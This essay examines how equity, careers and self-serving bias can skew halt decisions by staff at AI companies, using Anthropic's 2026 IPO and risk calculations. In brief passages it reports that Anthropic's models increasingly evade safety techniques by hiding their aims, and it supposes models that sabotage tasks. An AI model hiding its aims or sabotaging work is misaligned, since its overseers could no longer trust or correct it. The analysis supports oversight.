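# Conflicts of interest among staff of safety-focused AI companies

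## What a conflict of interest is and how these companies are set up

Someone has a conflict of interest when a secondary interest, such as money or career, could improperly influence a judgement they have a duty to make. A doctor who owns shares in the maker of a drug has one when choosing what to prescribe. Many people at the companies that build the most capable AI systems have one too. Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) all say that they work for the benefit of humanity, and some of their people think the technology could do humanity enormous harm. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company acknowledged that people inside it share the concern.

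If the concern proved justified, someone would have to make a halt decision, meaning a decision to delay, pause or abandon the training or release of an AI system on safety grounds. (Training is the long computation in which a system acquires its abilities from data.) The staff would probably see the need first, but their pay, shares and careers depend on the work continuing.

### The definition

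The most widely used account of conflicts of interest comes from medicine and has three elements (Thompson, 2009, *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*). The primary interest is the purpose of the professional's work, such as healthy patients or sound research. The secondary interest is anything else the professional may want from it, usually money but also promotion, recognition or favours to friends. The conflict is a set of circumstances in which, going by past experience, the secondary interest may well get more weight than it should. Thompson sees nothing wrong with wanting money or promotion as such. Rules concentrate on money because it is easier to count and police, though he does not think it corrupts more than other secondary interests.

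Thompson thinks a conflict of interest exists whether or not anyone gives way to it, so the common reply "I would never let money sway me" misses the point. Patients and the public cannot inspect a doctor's motives, seriously trying to would be intrusive, and doctors do not always know their own motives. The rules are therefore based on a person's situation rather than their character.

The philosopher Michael Davis similarly defines a conflict of interest in terms of judgement. *Fiduciary Duties, Conflict of Interest and Proper Exercise of Judgment* (Valsan, 2016) sets out Davis's two-part test: a person is in a relationship that requires them to exercise judgement in someone else's service, and they have an interest that tends to interfere with doing so properly. Judgement here means making decisions that can't be settled by following a set procedure. In Davis's examples, a bank president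 needs no judgement to decide whether to embezzle, while a theatre critic needs a good deal to say how good a play is. Davis also imagines refereeing his own son's football match. He would find it harder than a stranger to tell when his son had committed a foul, and he could not say whether he would be too lenient or too strict. He compares the interest to dirt in a sensitive gauge, which still gives readings but with an unknown error.

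A conflict of interest can make a competent person less reliable, and the error can run in either direction. *Michael Davis' Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"* discusses an academic engineer whose university wants them on a committee that awards research grants while they are applying for one of the grants. The university proposes the usual fix, which is to leave the room when their own proposal comes up. Davis doubts that this is enough, because the engineer would still be scoring rivals for the same money. "Even you cannot know whose interest you will in fact serve," he writes, since the engineer might mark rivals down, or might try too hard to be fair and mark them up.

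Philosophers still disagree about exactly what counts as a conflict of interest. Schwab (2019), in *Defining Conflicts of Interest in Terms of Judgment*, called a clear definition elusive and proposed one that is broader than Davis's but also based on the threat to good judgement. The disagreement matters little for halt decisions, which require a great deal of judgement and clearly fall within all of these definitions.

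Conflicts also vary in severity. In Thompson's scheme, undue influence becomes more likely as the secondary interest grows relative to normal income in the profession, as the tie becomes longer and closer, and as the person has more discretion over the decision. The possible harm depends on what is at stake, how widely the consequences spread, and whether someone without a conflict can review the decision. A laboratory technician generally has a milder conflict than the scientist in charge of the trial. By the same reasoning, an engineer who maintains an AI company's billing software has a much milder conflict than a colleague who signs off a model as safe, even if they hold equal shares.

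### Three ways for a judgement to fail

Suppose an AI company releases a model it should have held back, and three of its researchers had the evidence. Money could have influenced each researcher in a different way.

- **Biased belief.** A researcher read the test results and sincerely concluded that the model was safe, where an equally expert colleague with no shares would have been alarmed.
- **A different preference.** A researcher read the results correctly and thought the risk worth taking, because the release would bring her gains that most of the people exposed to the risk would never see.
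- **Silence.** A researcher read the results correctly, wanted the company to stop, and kept quiet for fear of what speaking up would cost him.

The central distinction in Valsan's article is between biased belief and the knowing pursuit of gain. Courts have long explained the strict rules on fiduciaries (trustees, company directors and others whom the law binds to act for someone else) as a deterrent against temptation. Valsan thinks this misdescribes the danger. A trustee who knowingly helps himself is committing misappropriation, which goes beyond a conflict of interest. The typical conflicted trustee is trying to serve the beneficiary but gives the relevant considerations the wrong weights, so telling him to resist temptation achieves little. The researcher with a different preference doesn't fit either description neatly. She need not be cheating anyone, since nobody has established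 how much risk humanity would accept in exchange for better AI, and she may defend her choice openly.

Employees' silence has a close parallel in hospitals. *Conflict of Interest*, an encyclopedia entry on health care, notes that nurses, unlike many doctors, are usually employees. One hospital nurse was fired for telling a patient about alternative cancer treatments, although the dismissal was later overturned on procedural grounds. Another was fired for refusing to dialyse a patient when she believed the treatment was pointless and inhumane. Both nurses had a view about what was right, but each began with conflicting obligations to the institution and the patient. Each acquired a conflict of interest once siding with the patient could harm her personally.

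All three cases look the same from outside the company because the model is released in each, but they need different remedies. Legal protection for whistleblowers does not help when a researcher sees nothing to report, and a course on bias will not change the behavior of someone who has already read the evidence correctly. Removing employees' shares might help with belief and preference, but an employee without shares can still be fired for speaking up.

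### What the companies say they are for

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the three companies' missions. Google DeepMind's is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". OpenAI's charter declares a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity. Anthropic has written its purpose into its certificate of incorporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, gives that purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit.

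These statements matter to the definition because there is no conflict of interest without a duty. An engineer at an ordinary manufacturer owes her judgement chiefly to her employer. But at a company that says it exists to benefit humanity, an employee who judges whether a model is safe is at least arguably doing so on humanity's behalf. Humanity's interest is then the primary interest, which her shares in the company might lead her to neglect.

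None of the three formulas includes a promise to stop, but a company that took the word "responsibly" seriously might have to stop in some cases. It might need to hold back a finished model until its safeguards against misuse worked, or break off training because a model had begun to hide what it was doing. The second case is plausible, since Anthropic told investors, according to Nolan, that its models now get around some safety techniques more easily than before, including by hiding their aims. The most costly halt would be to give up a whole line of work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the core of the company's business plan to be AI that helps build better AI, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals without this.

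The same missions can also support carrying on. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson describing the aim as a "race to the top on safety", in which the company shows that careful development can succeed commercially and so pushes its competitors to compete on care. On that view, a company that stopped alone would lose its influence while the others continued. The argument may be right, but it also suits everyone who holds the company's shares. The mission statement cannot settle whether to stop or carry on, so somebody has to use judgement.

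Successive changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy have left more to the discretion of the people in charge, and on Thompson's scale more discretion means a more severe conflict. The first version, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe, as the critical blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts. Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced some numerical thresholds with qualitative ones. Version 3.0, on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. According to the newsletter article *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the company replaced it with a roadmap of non-binding goals, regular risk reports, and outside expert review in certain cases. In June 2026 Anthropic still said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing down, as Buntz (2026) reported in *Anthropic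 floats a pause on AI development*. But Mowshowitz understood the October prospectus to mean that the company would admit outside evaluators but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

The board of directors, the small group that oversees a company and appoints its chief executive, normally makes the final decision on a halt. Shareholders ordinarily elect the board, but at Anthropic the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint a majority of the directors. The company describes the trustees as financially disinterested, meaning that they hold no stake whose value depends on their decisions.

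The kind of company affects what its board may lawfully do. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a traditional for-profit corporation. OpenAI began as a non-profit, became a hybrid with capped profits and is now a public benefit corporation, as is Anthropic. Many American companies incorporate in Delaware, where directors of a conventional company may consider other people's interests only to the extent that doing so benefits shareholders financially, as Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains. A public benefit corporation also exists to make a profit, but section 365 of the Delaware Code requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated public benefit. In July 2026, a Delaware court held that directors of such a company who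 approve a sale of control need not get the most money for shareholders (Wachtell Lipton, 2026).

So the board of a public benefit corporation could halt a profitable project without having to show that shareholders would eventually gain. But the law does not require it to do so, and under the same section a director owes no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. When the stated benefit is humanity's, this excludes nearly everyone from the directors' duties. Lévesque concludes that all three companies end up resolving tensions in favour of financial interest, whatever their legal form.

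The balancing duty also complicates the definition. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* distinguishes a conflict of interest from a conflict of obligation, in which two legitimate duties conflict and neither has priority in advance. Seeking a return for shareholders is part of a director's job, while the director's own shares are a secondary interest, but both depend on the same share price. A director who says "we can't afford to stop" may be speaking from duty or from self-interest, and may be unable to tell which.

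### How the companies pay their staff

Staff at these companies commonly receive equity, a share in the company's value, on top of their salary. Equity can be stock, which the employee owns outright, or it can be options or restricted stock units. An option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed now, so it pays off only if the share price rises above that price. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share once they meet certain conditions, usually staying at the company long enough.

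Vesting, the schedule by which promised equity becomes the employee's own, gives employees a financial reason to stay. If a company promises an engineer 4,000 units over four years in equal monthly instalments and she leaves after eighteen months, she keeps 1,500 and forfeits 2,500. That loss is part of the cost of resigning in protest. The value of the units she keeps still depends on how the company performs, so she may still have a financial interest when she speaks about it in public.

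Shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash because there is no open market for them. The company may occasionally arrange a tender offer, in which staff can sell some of their shares to investors. Otherwise, they wait for an initial public offering (IPO), after which the shares trade on a stock exchange. Even then, most insiders cannot sell immediately. According to the US government's investor guide *Initial Public Offerings Lockup Agreements*, a lock-up agreement bars them from selling for a set period, usually 180 days, and extends to employees and their friends and family.

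MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) describes a more gradual timetable for lifting restrictions on share sales at Anthropic, based on the prospectus. The company sold its shares at $83. They opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading and were at $88.30 on 20 November. Directors, officers, and current and former employees and consultants, except founders, could sell up to 315 million shares immediately. Another 303 million shares, some held by business partners, can be sold from 15 December, and more will follow in stages over the next year. The restrictions cover about 15.5 billion shares in total, including those that could be issued through options, stock units and convertible notes.

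An employee whose release date is still months off can see what her shares are worth every day but cannot sell them. If the company announced a halt in the meantime, the share price would reflect it within minutes. Google DeepMind's staff are in a somewhat different position, since Alphabet's shares have traded publicly for two decades and their value also depends on search and advertising.

### Why their judgement still counts

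Fung and Thompson warn that rules on conflicts of interest can miss cases that matter, but can also treat harmless ones as conflicts and fail to account for the downsides of prohibition. At an AI company, barring everyone with shares from having a say in whether to stop would exclude the people who trained the model, who know things about its behaviour that an outsider would need months to learn, if the outsider ever got access. Thompson gives the medical example of a scientist who discovered a treatment and holds the patent on it. Letting that scientist help design the trial may be the only way to get valid results.

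The advantage has limits. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. It said that it could lose sight of parts of its own operations as a result. Davis ends his commentary on the grant committee with the line that cemeteries are full of indispensable men, which he attributes to de Gaulle.

Many of the staff also joined because they worried about the dangers of AI. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they felt that OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and most of the early recruits came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan's article on the company's culture. These people worried about catastrophe before they had any shares to protect. The company now employs more than 5,000 people, and the early recruits' motives are weaker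 evidence of why later employees joined.

Staff would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else, which gives them a reason for caution that executives who live far upwind of their polluting factory do not have. But a private gain can still lead staff to accept more risk than the public would. Suppose that releasing a model brings each person a benefit B and carries a probability p of a disaster that does each person harm L. Someone outside the company gains on balance if p is below B/L. An employee who also receives a private gain G gains on balance if p is below (B + G)/L. If B is 1, L is 100 and G is 1, the outsider's limit is 1 per cent and the employee's is 2 per cent. The shared danger limits the risk the employee will accept, but her limit is twice the public's, even if her beliefs are unbiased. The shared danger restrains her less when the harm would fall mainly on other people, as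 in a cyberattack on a distant hospital.

Davis allows a professional to keep working under a conflict of interest if the work does not bring the profession into disrepute and the employer or client, properly warned, agrees to it. An AI company can give that consent as an employer, but it is much harder to see who could give it on behalf of humanity, whose benefit the company names as its purpose. Thompson would let a conflicted expert take part where the work needs the expertise, but only under sustained and independent oversight, because without such oversight managing a conflict amounts to permitting it.

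## What staff stand to lose if development stops

The extra risk an employee will accept for a private gain depends on the size of that gain. For many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, equity is probably the largest part of it. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave its shares a public price, so outsiders can now estimate what a halt in development would cost its staff.

### What the shares are worth

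Anthropic's final prospectus lists about 1.77 billion shares under outstanding options and 1.03 billion under restricted stock units, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). At the offer price of $83, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November, those shares are worth $232.5 billion, an average of about $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees.

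Most employees have much less than that, mainly because the earliest staff hold a large part of the pool. Option holders must also pay for their shares. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports an average price of $2.91, which takes only about $5 billion off the total. Tax will take much more. Cameron cites model-based estimates from the site Hill.com that nearly every employee has more than $1 million, up to 2,800 have more than $10 million, and 600 have more than $100 million. On those figures, an employee in the middle of the range has about $10 million. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) cites a more cautious count of at least 400 people with more than $100 million.

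Much of this wealth comes from the rise in the share price since the company made the grants. An option at the average price brings its holder $80.09 at the offer price. The rise also makes it hard to say how much of pay is equity. An engineer who joins on a salary of $400,000, with stock units worth another $400,000 a year at that day's share price, gets half her pay in equity. If the share price rises fivefold, the same units bring in $2 million a year and equity is 83 per cent of her pay.

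The actual rise was steeper. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025. The offer price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, about 24 times as much, though each share rose by less because the company issued new shares in between. For someone who joined that spring with a substantial share grant, salary is now probably a small part of their pay.

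OpenAI's shares are not publicly traded, so its staff have depended on tender offers to sell them. Current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025 at a company valuation of $500 billion, and about $7 billion more in a sale reported in August 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. In the second sale, the company bought the shares itself instead of inviting outside investors, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). Even before that sale, Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026) put the amount that staff of OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out at $14 billion. OpenAI confidentially filed its own prospectus in June, as the journalist 李 notes in *IPO前再套现*, so its staff may soon face the same situation as Anthropic's.

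An employee who sells shares has less to lose from a halt. If she has $5 million in shares and sells $2 million of them, a 60 per cent fall in the share price costs her $1.8 million instead of $3 million. But in a tender offer earlier in 2026, Anthropic's staff sold less than the $5–6 billion of shares that investors had reportedly wanted to buy. 金融界 suggests that some of them may have held back because they expected a better price after the listing. If so, they chose to keep a larger stake in the company than they had to.

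### When staff can sell

Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their stock on the first day of trading, and another 35 per cent becomes eligible for sale after the company reports its 2026 results, according to Fore. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) explains that the lock-up for most holders lasts up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, but could end sooner if the company reports its first-quarter results before then. An employee with $5 million in vested stock at the offer price could therefore sell $500,000 of it in November and $1.75 million after the annual results, but would have to keep the other $2.75 million until the spring.

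If Anthropic had to decide in January 2027 whether to hold back a model, most of its staff would still have at least nine-tenths of their stock. Holding back a model a year later might cost many of them much less. An employee's conflict is probably most severe shortly before she plans to sell, because a fall in the price would reduce what she is about to receive. Once she has sold her stock, she would lose nothing as a shareholder if an accident happened.

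The share price can also fall sharply without a halt in development. *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares lost more than a quarter of their opening price in four trading days, during a general fall in technology shares, and were below the offer price by 24 November. Staff who are used to such swings may find a short delay easier to bear than the sums at stake suggest.

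In July 2026 Anthropic was also discussing with advisers whether to make all employees sell their shares through preset trading plans, which fix the timing, quantity and price of sales in advance. It had not made a final decision, according to 董's *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例*, which drew on The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*. Companies normally reserve such plans for executives. Even in the S&P 100, an index of large American companies, only 13 per cent of companies require or encourage directors and executives to trade exclusively through them.

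The preset selling plans were mainly meant to prevent insider trading at a company that shares a lot of information internally. Under such a plan, a researcher who had just seen alarming test results could not rush to sell before the public heard about them. But she would still have a stake in the shares she had not yet sold, and the plan could stop her from selling them all at once to remove that conflict before judging a model.

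### The founders' pledge

Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns between 237 and 241 million shares after the offering, in which each of them also sold about 3.38 million shares for some $280 million, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. With 240 million as a round figure, a founder's holding at the offer price is:

240 million × $83 = $19.92 billion

All seven founders have pledged to give 80 per cent of their equity to philanthropic causes. Each would give away $15.94 billion and keep $3.98 billion. The pledges total about $112 billion, the same figure Canelakes quotes from the Associated Press. If a halt cut the share price by 60 per cent, each founder would lose about $2.4 billion of the money they mean to keep and $9.6 billion of the money they mean to give away.

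The prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so a founder could still back out. The founders' lock-up lasts up to a year, although Tangermann reports that they can sell up to 29 per cent of their holdings after the first-quarter results. If they all keep their pledges, they personally have four-fifths less money at stake in the decision. The remaining money may not matter much either, since a person with $1.6 billion can live much as they would with $4 billion.

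But a donor still wants the gift to be large. Thompson counts recognition as a secondary interest, and a gift of $16 billion brings more of it than a gift of $6 billion. A donor may also care deeply about what the money will achieve. That isn't selfish, but it makes the donor's hopes depend on the share price.

A donor who valued all lives equally would still have little reason to resist a halt. If charities save one life for every $5,000 they receive, the $9.6 billion that one founder's causes would lose could have saved about 1.9 million people. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, a halt would save as many lives on average by cutting its probability by 0.024 percentage points. To match all seven founders' pledges, a halt would have to cut the probability by 0.17 points. On these assumptions, the loss to charity justifies continuing development only if a halt would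 reduce the risk very little. The pledge seems more dangerous as a source of bias, because a founder thinking of the people the money could save may read ambiguous test results too hopefully.

An Anthropic founder can give away 98 per cent of their shares and still help direct the 50.1 per cent of the shareholder vote that the founders hold together, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. This is arguably better for a decision to halt development, because voters with fewer shares have less to lose, though critics may dislike the concentration of power.

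About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a staff donation programme. Canelakes reports that the company matches pledged shares three for one for longer-serving employees and one for one for newer ones. A longer-serving employee who pledges $1 million in shares therefore directs $4 million to charity, and a 60 per cent fall in the share price costs her causes $2.4 million. The company has also put about 5 per cent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. The news site TechCrunch estimated that the fund, the staff pledges and the matching shares were worth about $156 billion at roughly $95 a share. At $83 a share they would be worth about $136 billion, leaving some $20 billion less for charity.

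A completed gift removes more of the conflict than a pledge does. Once a charity has received and sold the shares, the donor has no reason to protect the share price for the charity's sake. Many Anthropic employees cannot yet give away most of their shares because the lock-up covers gifts as well as sales.

### How much risk would justify the loss

Consider an invented employee with $5 million in shares who would lose 60 per cent of their value, or $3 million, in a halt. Suppose she values her own survival at $12 million, which is about the size of the figures that American regulators use. If she thought only of her own money and her own life, she would favour a halt when

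reduction in her risk of death × $12 million > $3 million

that is, when it cut her risk of death by more than 25 percentage points. If carrying on meant a 30 per cent chance of dying and stopping would reduce that to 10 per cent, she would still want to carry on.

In general, the break-even reduction is *fE/V*, where *E* is the value of her shares, *f* is the fraction of that value she would lose, and *V* is the value she puts on her survival. The 60 per cent loss is only an assumption. A short delay to one release might lower the share price by 5 per cent, which would make the break-even reduction 2.1 points. Abandoning the company's main line of work might make her shares almost worthless.

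Hardly anyone is this selfish, and the threshold drops sharply once the employee also values other people's lives. The table values every life at $12 million and assumes a catastrophe that would kill everyone. Its last two rows include the loss to all shareholders, assumed to be 60 per cent of the value of a $1.5 trillion company.

| What the employee counts | Cost of the halt | Value of the lives at risk | Break-even cut in risk (percentage points) |
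|---|---|---|---|
| Her own shares and life | $3 million | $12 million | 25 |
| Her own shares, and the lives of her family of four | $3 million | $48 million | 6.25 |
| All shareholders' losses and everyone's lives | $900 billion | $96,000 trillion | 0.0009 |
| The same, plus $10 trillion in benefits that the world forgoes | $10.9 trillion | $96,000 trillion | 0.011 |

The purely selfish threshold is more than two thousand times the one in the last row. The exact ratio means little because several of the inputs are weak.

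Economists estimate the value of a life from how people value small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $120 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $12 million to prevent one death on average. Most people would demand far more than a quarter of that sum, $3 million, to accept a 25 per cent chance of death, so the selfish threshold for a real person is probably well below 25 percentage points.

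The value someone puts on survival also depends on how rich they are. An employee with the average holding of $44 million would lose $26.4 million in the same halt. With *V* fixed at $12 million, the formula gives a break-even reduction of 220 points, which absurdly implies that she would rather face certain death than lose the money. If *V* rose in proportion to her shares, the threshold would stay at 25 points however rich she became. A colleague with ten times the shares therefore won't necessarily tolerate ten times the risk.

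The benefits that the world forgoes are the most disputed input. A halt could delay new medicines, and someone who expects a great deal from AI might think the table's $10 trillion far too low. About 60 million people die each year. If AI were about to prevent all of those deaths, a one-year halt would lead to 60 million deaths, and it would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points to save as many lives. That is a much larger cut than the one in the table, but still far below 25 points. A halt of many years would require an even larger cut.

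All these cases depend on how much the halt reduces the risk, which may be much less than the risk itself. An employee might believe that AI has a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone and that her company could lower this only to 29 per cent by stopping, because its rivals would carry on. A reduction of one percentage point is too small for the selfish employee to favour stopping, but it is about ninety times the threshold in the table's last row. Much of the argument about whether a single company should stop depends on the size of this reduction, which nobody can measure.

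An employee has far less self-interested reason to prevent the disaster if it would kill, say, a million people chosen at random from the world's population. Her own chance of dying in it would be 1 in 8,000, so at the same value of life, preventing it for certain would be worth $1,500 to her personally, and only concern for others could outweigh a $3 million loss.

### How equity can favour safety

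Shares also give staff a reason to prevent accidents, since a serious one could ruin the company. Suppose a security programme costs a $1.5 trillion company $15 billion and lowers the chance of a ruinous accident by two percentage points. It saves shareholders $30 billion on average, so they should want it. Staff may want it even more than outside investors, because many employees have most of their wealth in their employer, while a pension fund owns shares in hundreds of companies and can absorb the loss of one. This incentive should work best against accidents that people would quickly trace to the company, such as a theft of customers' data or a model that destroys a client's files.

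Shareholders' financial incentive to prevent an accident weakens when the damage could exceed the company's value. They can lose their whole stake, but the law does not normally make them pay for damage beyond that. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion is considering a release that has a 95 per cent chance of adding $100 billion to its value and a 5 per cent chance of causing an accident that bankrupts it and does $20 trillion of damage to everyone else. Shareholders would gain $20 billion on average, while the expected damage to everyone else would be $1 trillion. A safer design that halved the damage from an accident but still left the company bankrupt would be worth nothing to them as shareholders.

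Some options encourage risk more strongly. An employee with an option to buy a share at $83 makes $37 if the price is $120 when she exercises it, but she makes nothing whether the price is $40 or zero. She therefore stands to gain from a gamble that might double the share price or destroy the company, even when it is a bad gamble for an ordinary shareholder. Most of Anthropic's existing options do not work this way, because their average exercise price is only $2.91. Their holders would lose nearly as much in a collapse as people who own the shares.

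Equity also gives staff little financial incentive to prevent harm that would come after they sell. An employee who plans to sell all their shares in 2027 has no financial reason to worry about what a model's successors might do in 2032, unless buyers in 2027 are already worried about it. Equity gives staff no financial incentive to prevent human extinction. An investor who correctly predicted extinction could not enjoy the profits, so share prices are unlikely to reward a company for avoiding it.

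### Ties that remain without shares

An employee without shares would still have a salary to lose. Suppose she earns $400,000 a year. If development halts, she loses her job, spends six months looking for another, and takes one that pays $250,000. Over five years she loses $875,000, which on the earlier valuation of her life gives a break-even reduction of 7.3 points. Paying internal safety reviewers only in cash would therefore reduce this kind of conflict but not remove it.

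How much an employee would lose if development stopped depends on how specialised her skills are. Only a few companies own enough computing power to train the largest models, so some of what their engineers know is of little use elsewhere. A billing engineer, by contrast, could move to a bank. A researcher who studies how to control AI systems might find more work during a halt, if the company used the time to make its models safer.

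What staff would lose also depends on whether other companies stop. If one company halted alone, its engineers could probably find jobs at rivals, and their careers might hardly suffer. But its share price could fall sharply as customers moved to those rivals. If the whole industry stopped, no company would lose customers to another, but engineers would have nowhere to take their skills. An industry-wide halt would probably reduce the risk much more than a halt by one company, and it would also threaten careers more.

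Staff also depend on their colleagues' good opinion. In a small field, the people who decide on an engineer's next job may well have worked with her or know someone who has. If she becomes known as the person who wanted to shut the project down, they may hesitate to hire her. She runs this risk whether or not the company takes her advice, but she loses her $3 million in shares only if development stops.

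This difference can make a small career cost more important than a large shareholding. Suppose that openly supporting a halt costs an employee $50,000 in lost promotion and has a 1 in 100 chance of changing the decision. On average, she would have to lose that sum a hundred times to bring about one halt, so her career cost per halt is $5 million. Even if she had no shares, a halt would have to cut her own risk of death by 42 percentage points for speaking up to be worth it to her. With the $3 million loss on her shares added, it would have to cut that risk by 67 points. She may be quite certain that the company should stop and still decide that speaking up is not worth the loss. Some people speak up anyway. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns and, as Nolan reported, joined the protest outside its headquarters on the day the shares began trading.

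## How a financial stake changes what people sincerely believe

An employee who weighs $3 million in shares against a lower risk of catastrophe first has to estimate the risk, and the shares may affect her estimate. If they do, she will think that the model is safe and won't feel that she is trading safety for money.

A financial stake can produce self-serving bias, the tendency to judge sincerely, but wrongly, that the facts or fairness favour one's own interest. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that professionals often do not know how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, and calls this process "moral seduction".

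### How the bias gets in

Suppose a researcher must judge whether a new model will sabotage the work that users give it, and she has time to run only ten of fifty possible tests. If she hopes for a clean result, she will more easily think of reasons to pick tests the model will probably pass than reasons to pick the others. Psychologists call this "myside" bias. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) cites evidence that people are largely unaware of such selective attention and memory.

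A researcher with a financial stake may treat welcome and unwelcome results differently. She may move on when the model passes a test, but look for a bug and run the test again when it fails. Checking a surprising result is good practice, but checking only the unwelcome ones biases her errors towards passing the model. Suppose a dangerous model fails a certain test 80 per cent of the time. A researcher who accepts whatever the test shows will miss the danger 20 per cent of the time. If she believes a failure only when a second, independent run confirms it, that rises to 36 per cent (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). She may also look more careful than a colleague who ran the test once, because she has done more work.

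Finally, she has to decide what counts as safe enough. If the model sabotages one task in 2,000, she might reason that its predecessor was worse, or that human contractors are no more reliable. Either point could be fair. But if the rate had been one in 20,000, she might have thought one in 10,000 was a sensible limit, which this model would fail. Setting the limit in advance prevents this, which is a reason to worry about Anthropic's decision in 2024 to replace some numerical thresholds with qualitative ones.

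Small biases at each stage compound. An unbiased researcher might have a 90 per cent chance of choosing a revealing test, an 80 per cent chance of getting and accepting a bad result, and a 90 per cent chance of setting a limit that the model then fails. She would raise the alarm about 65 per cent of the time. A more hopeful colleague, with chances of 75, 64 and 75 per cent, would raise it 36 per cent of the time, though nobody could point to a dishonest step.

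Interest can even affect what people see. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a 1954 study in which Princeton and Dartmouth students watched a bad-tempered football game between their universities and counted the fouls. Each university's students counted fewer fouls by their own team than the other university's students did.

### Reading the evidence after learning one's side

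The best-known experiments on self-serving bias use a mock lawsuit, described in Autor's (2006) lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. One student plays a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after a collision, and another plays the car driver being sued. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case. Each privately guesses what a judge awarded, earning an extra dollar for coming within $5,000, and says what settlement a neutral person would think fair. They then have 30 minutes to agree on a sum, with every $10,000 in the case worth $1 of real money. Delay costs both students legal fees, and if they fail to agree, the judge's figure of $30,560 applies.

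In the first version, from 1993, the students playing the motorcyclist guessed an award $14,527 higher on average than those playing the driver, and their figure for a fair settlement was $17,709 higher, according to McAdams (1998). These gaps are large for a case worth about $30,000, especially since the students knew that both sides had read identical papers. The students also remembered more arguments for their own side than for the other.

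Pairs whose guesses were further apart settled less often, but this did not prove that bias was the cause, since stubborn people might both guess high and bargain badly. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) addressed this by varying when students of business, law or public policy learned which side they were on. Some learned before they read the file, and others only after they had read it and made their guesses. McAdams reports that 72 per cent of pairs settled in the first group and 94 per cent in the second. The two sides' guesses differed only in the first group.

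Both groups had the same money at stake when they bargained, so the stake seems to have caused bias by affecting how people read the evidence. Autor's notes give the hypothesis that people can take in information in a biased way more easily than they can change an unbiased estimate they have already made. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) likewise concludes that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information. An AI researcher with shares is always in the position more prone to bias, because she knows which answer would benefit her financially before she reads the test results.

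The students' views of the case were biased toward their own side, even though they had a financial reason to see it accurately. Those who failed to settle paid more in fees and went home with less money.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. People who knew their role before reading the case were again less likely to settle, but the effect was much smaller. A statistical analysis combining the old and new evidence indicated that there was probably no effect at all. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication a success, which is generous. Their reasons are that the results pointed the same way and that the way people weighed the legal arguments fully accounted for the drop in settlements. The original gap of 22 percentage points was probably an overestimate, and the effect on settlements is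 less certain than the effect on beliefs, which other experiments have also found.

In *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, Stark and Milyavsky (2019) had 468 students from twelve American law schools act as lawyers for one of the parties in an updated version of the same case. The students who most disliked ambiguity and wanted a definite answer were the most biased, both in predicting the award and in judging what was fair.

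Telling people about the bias does not seem to help. Babcock and colleagues write that students who were warned about it expected their opponents to be biased but thought themselves immune. Making people list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better. In an experiment with 98 business students, half had to do this before they made their guesses. Of those pairs, 4 per cent failed to settle, compared with 35 per cent of the others, and the average gap between the two sides' guesses fell from $21,783 to $4,676.

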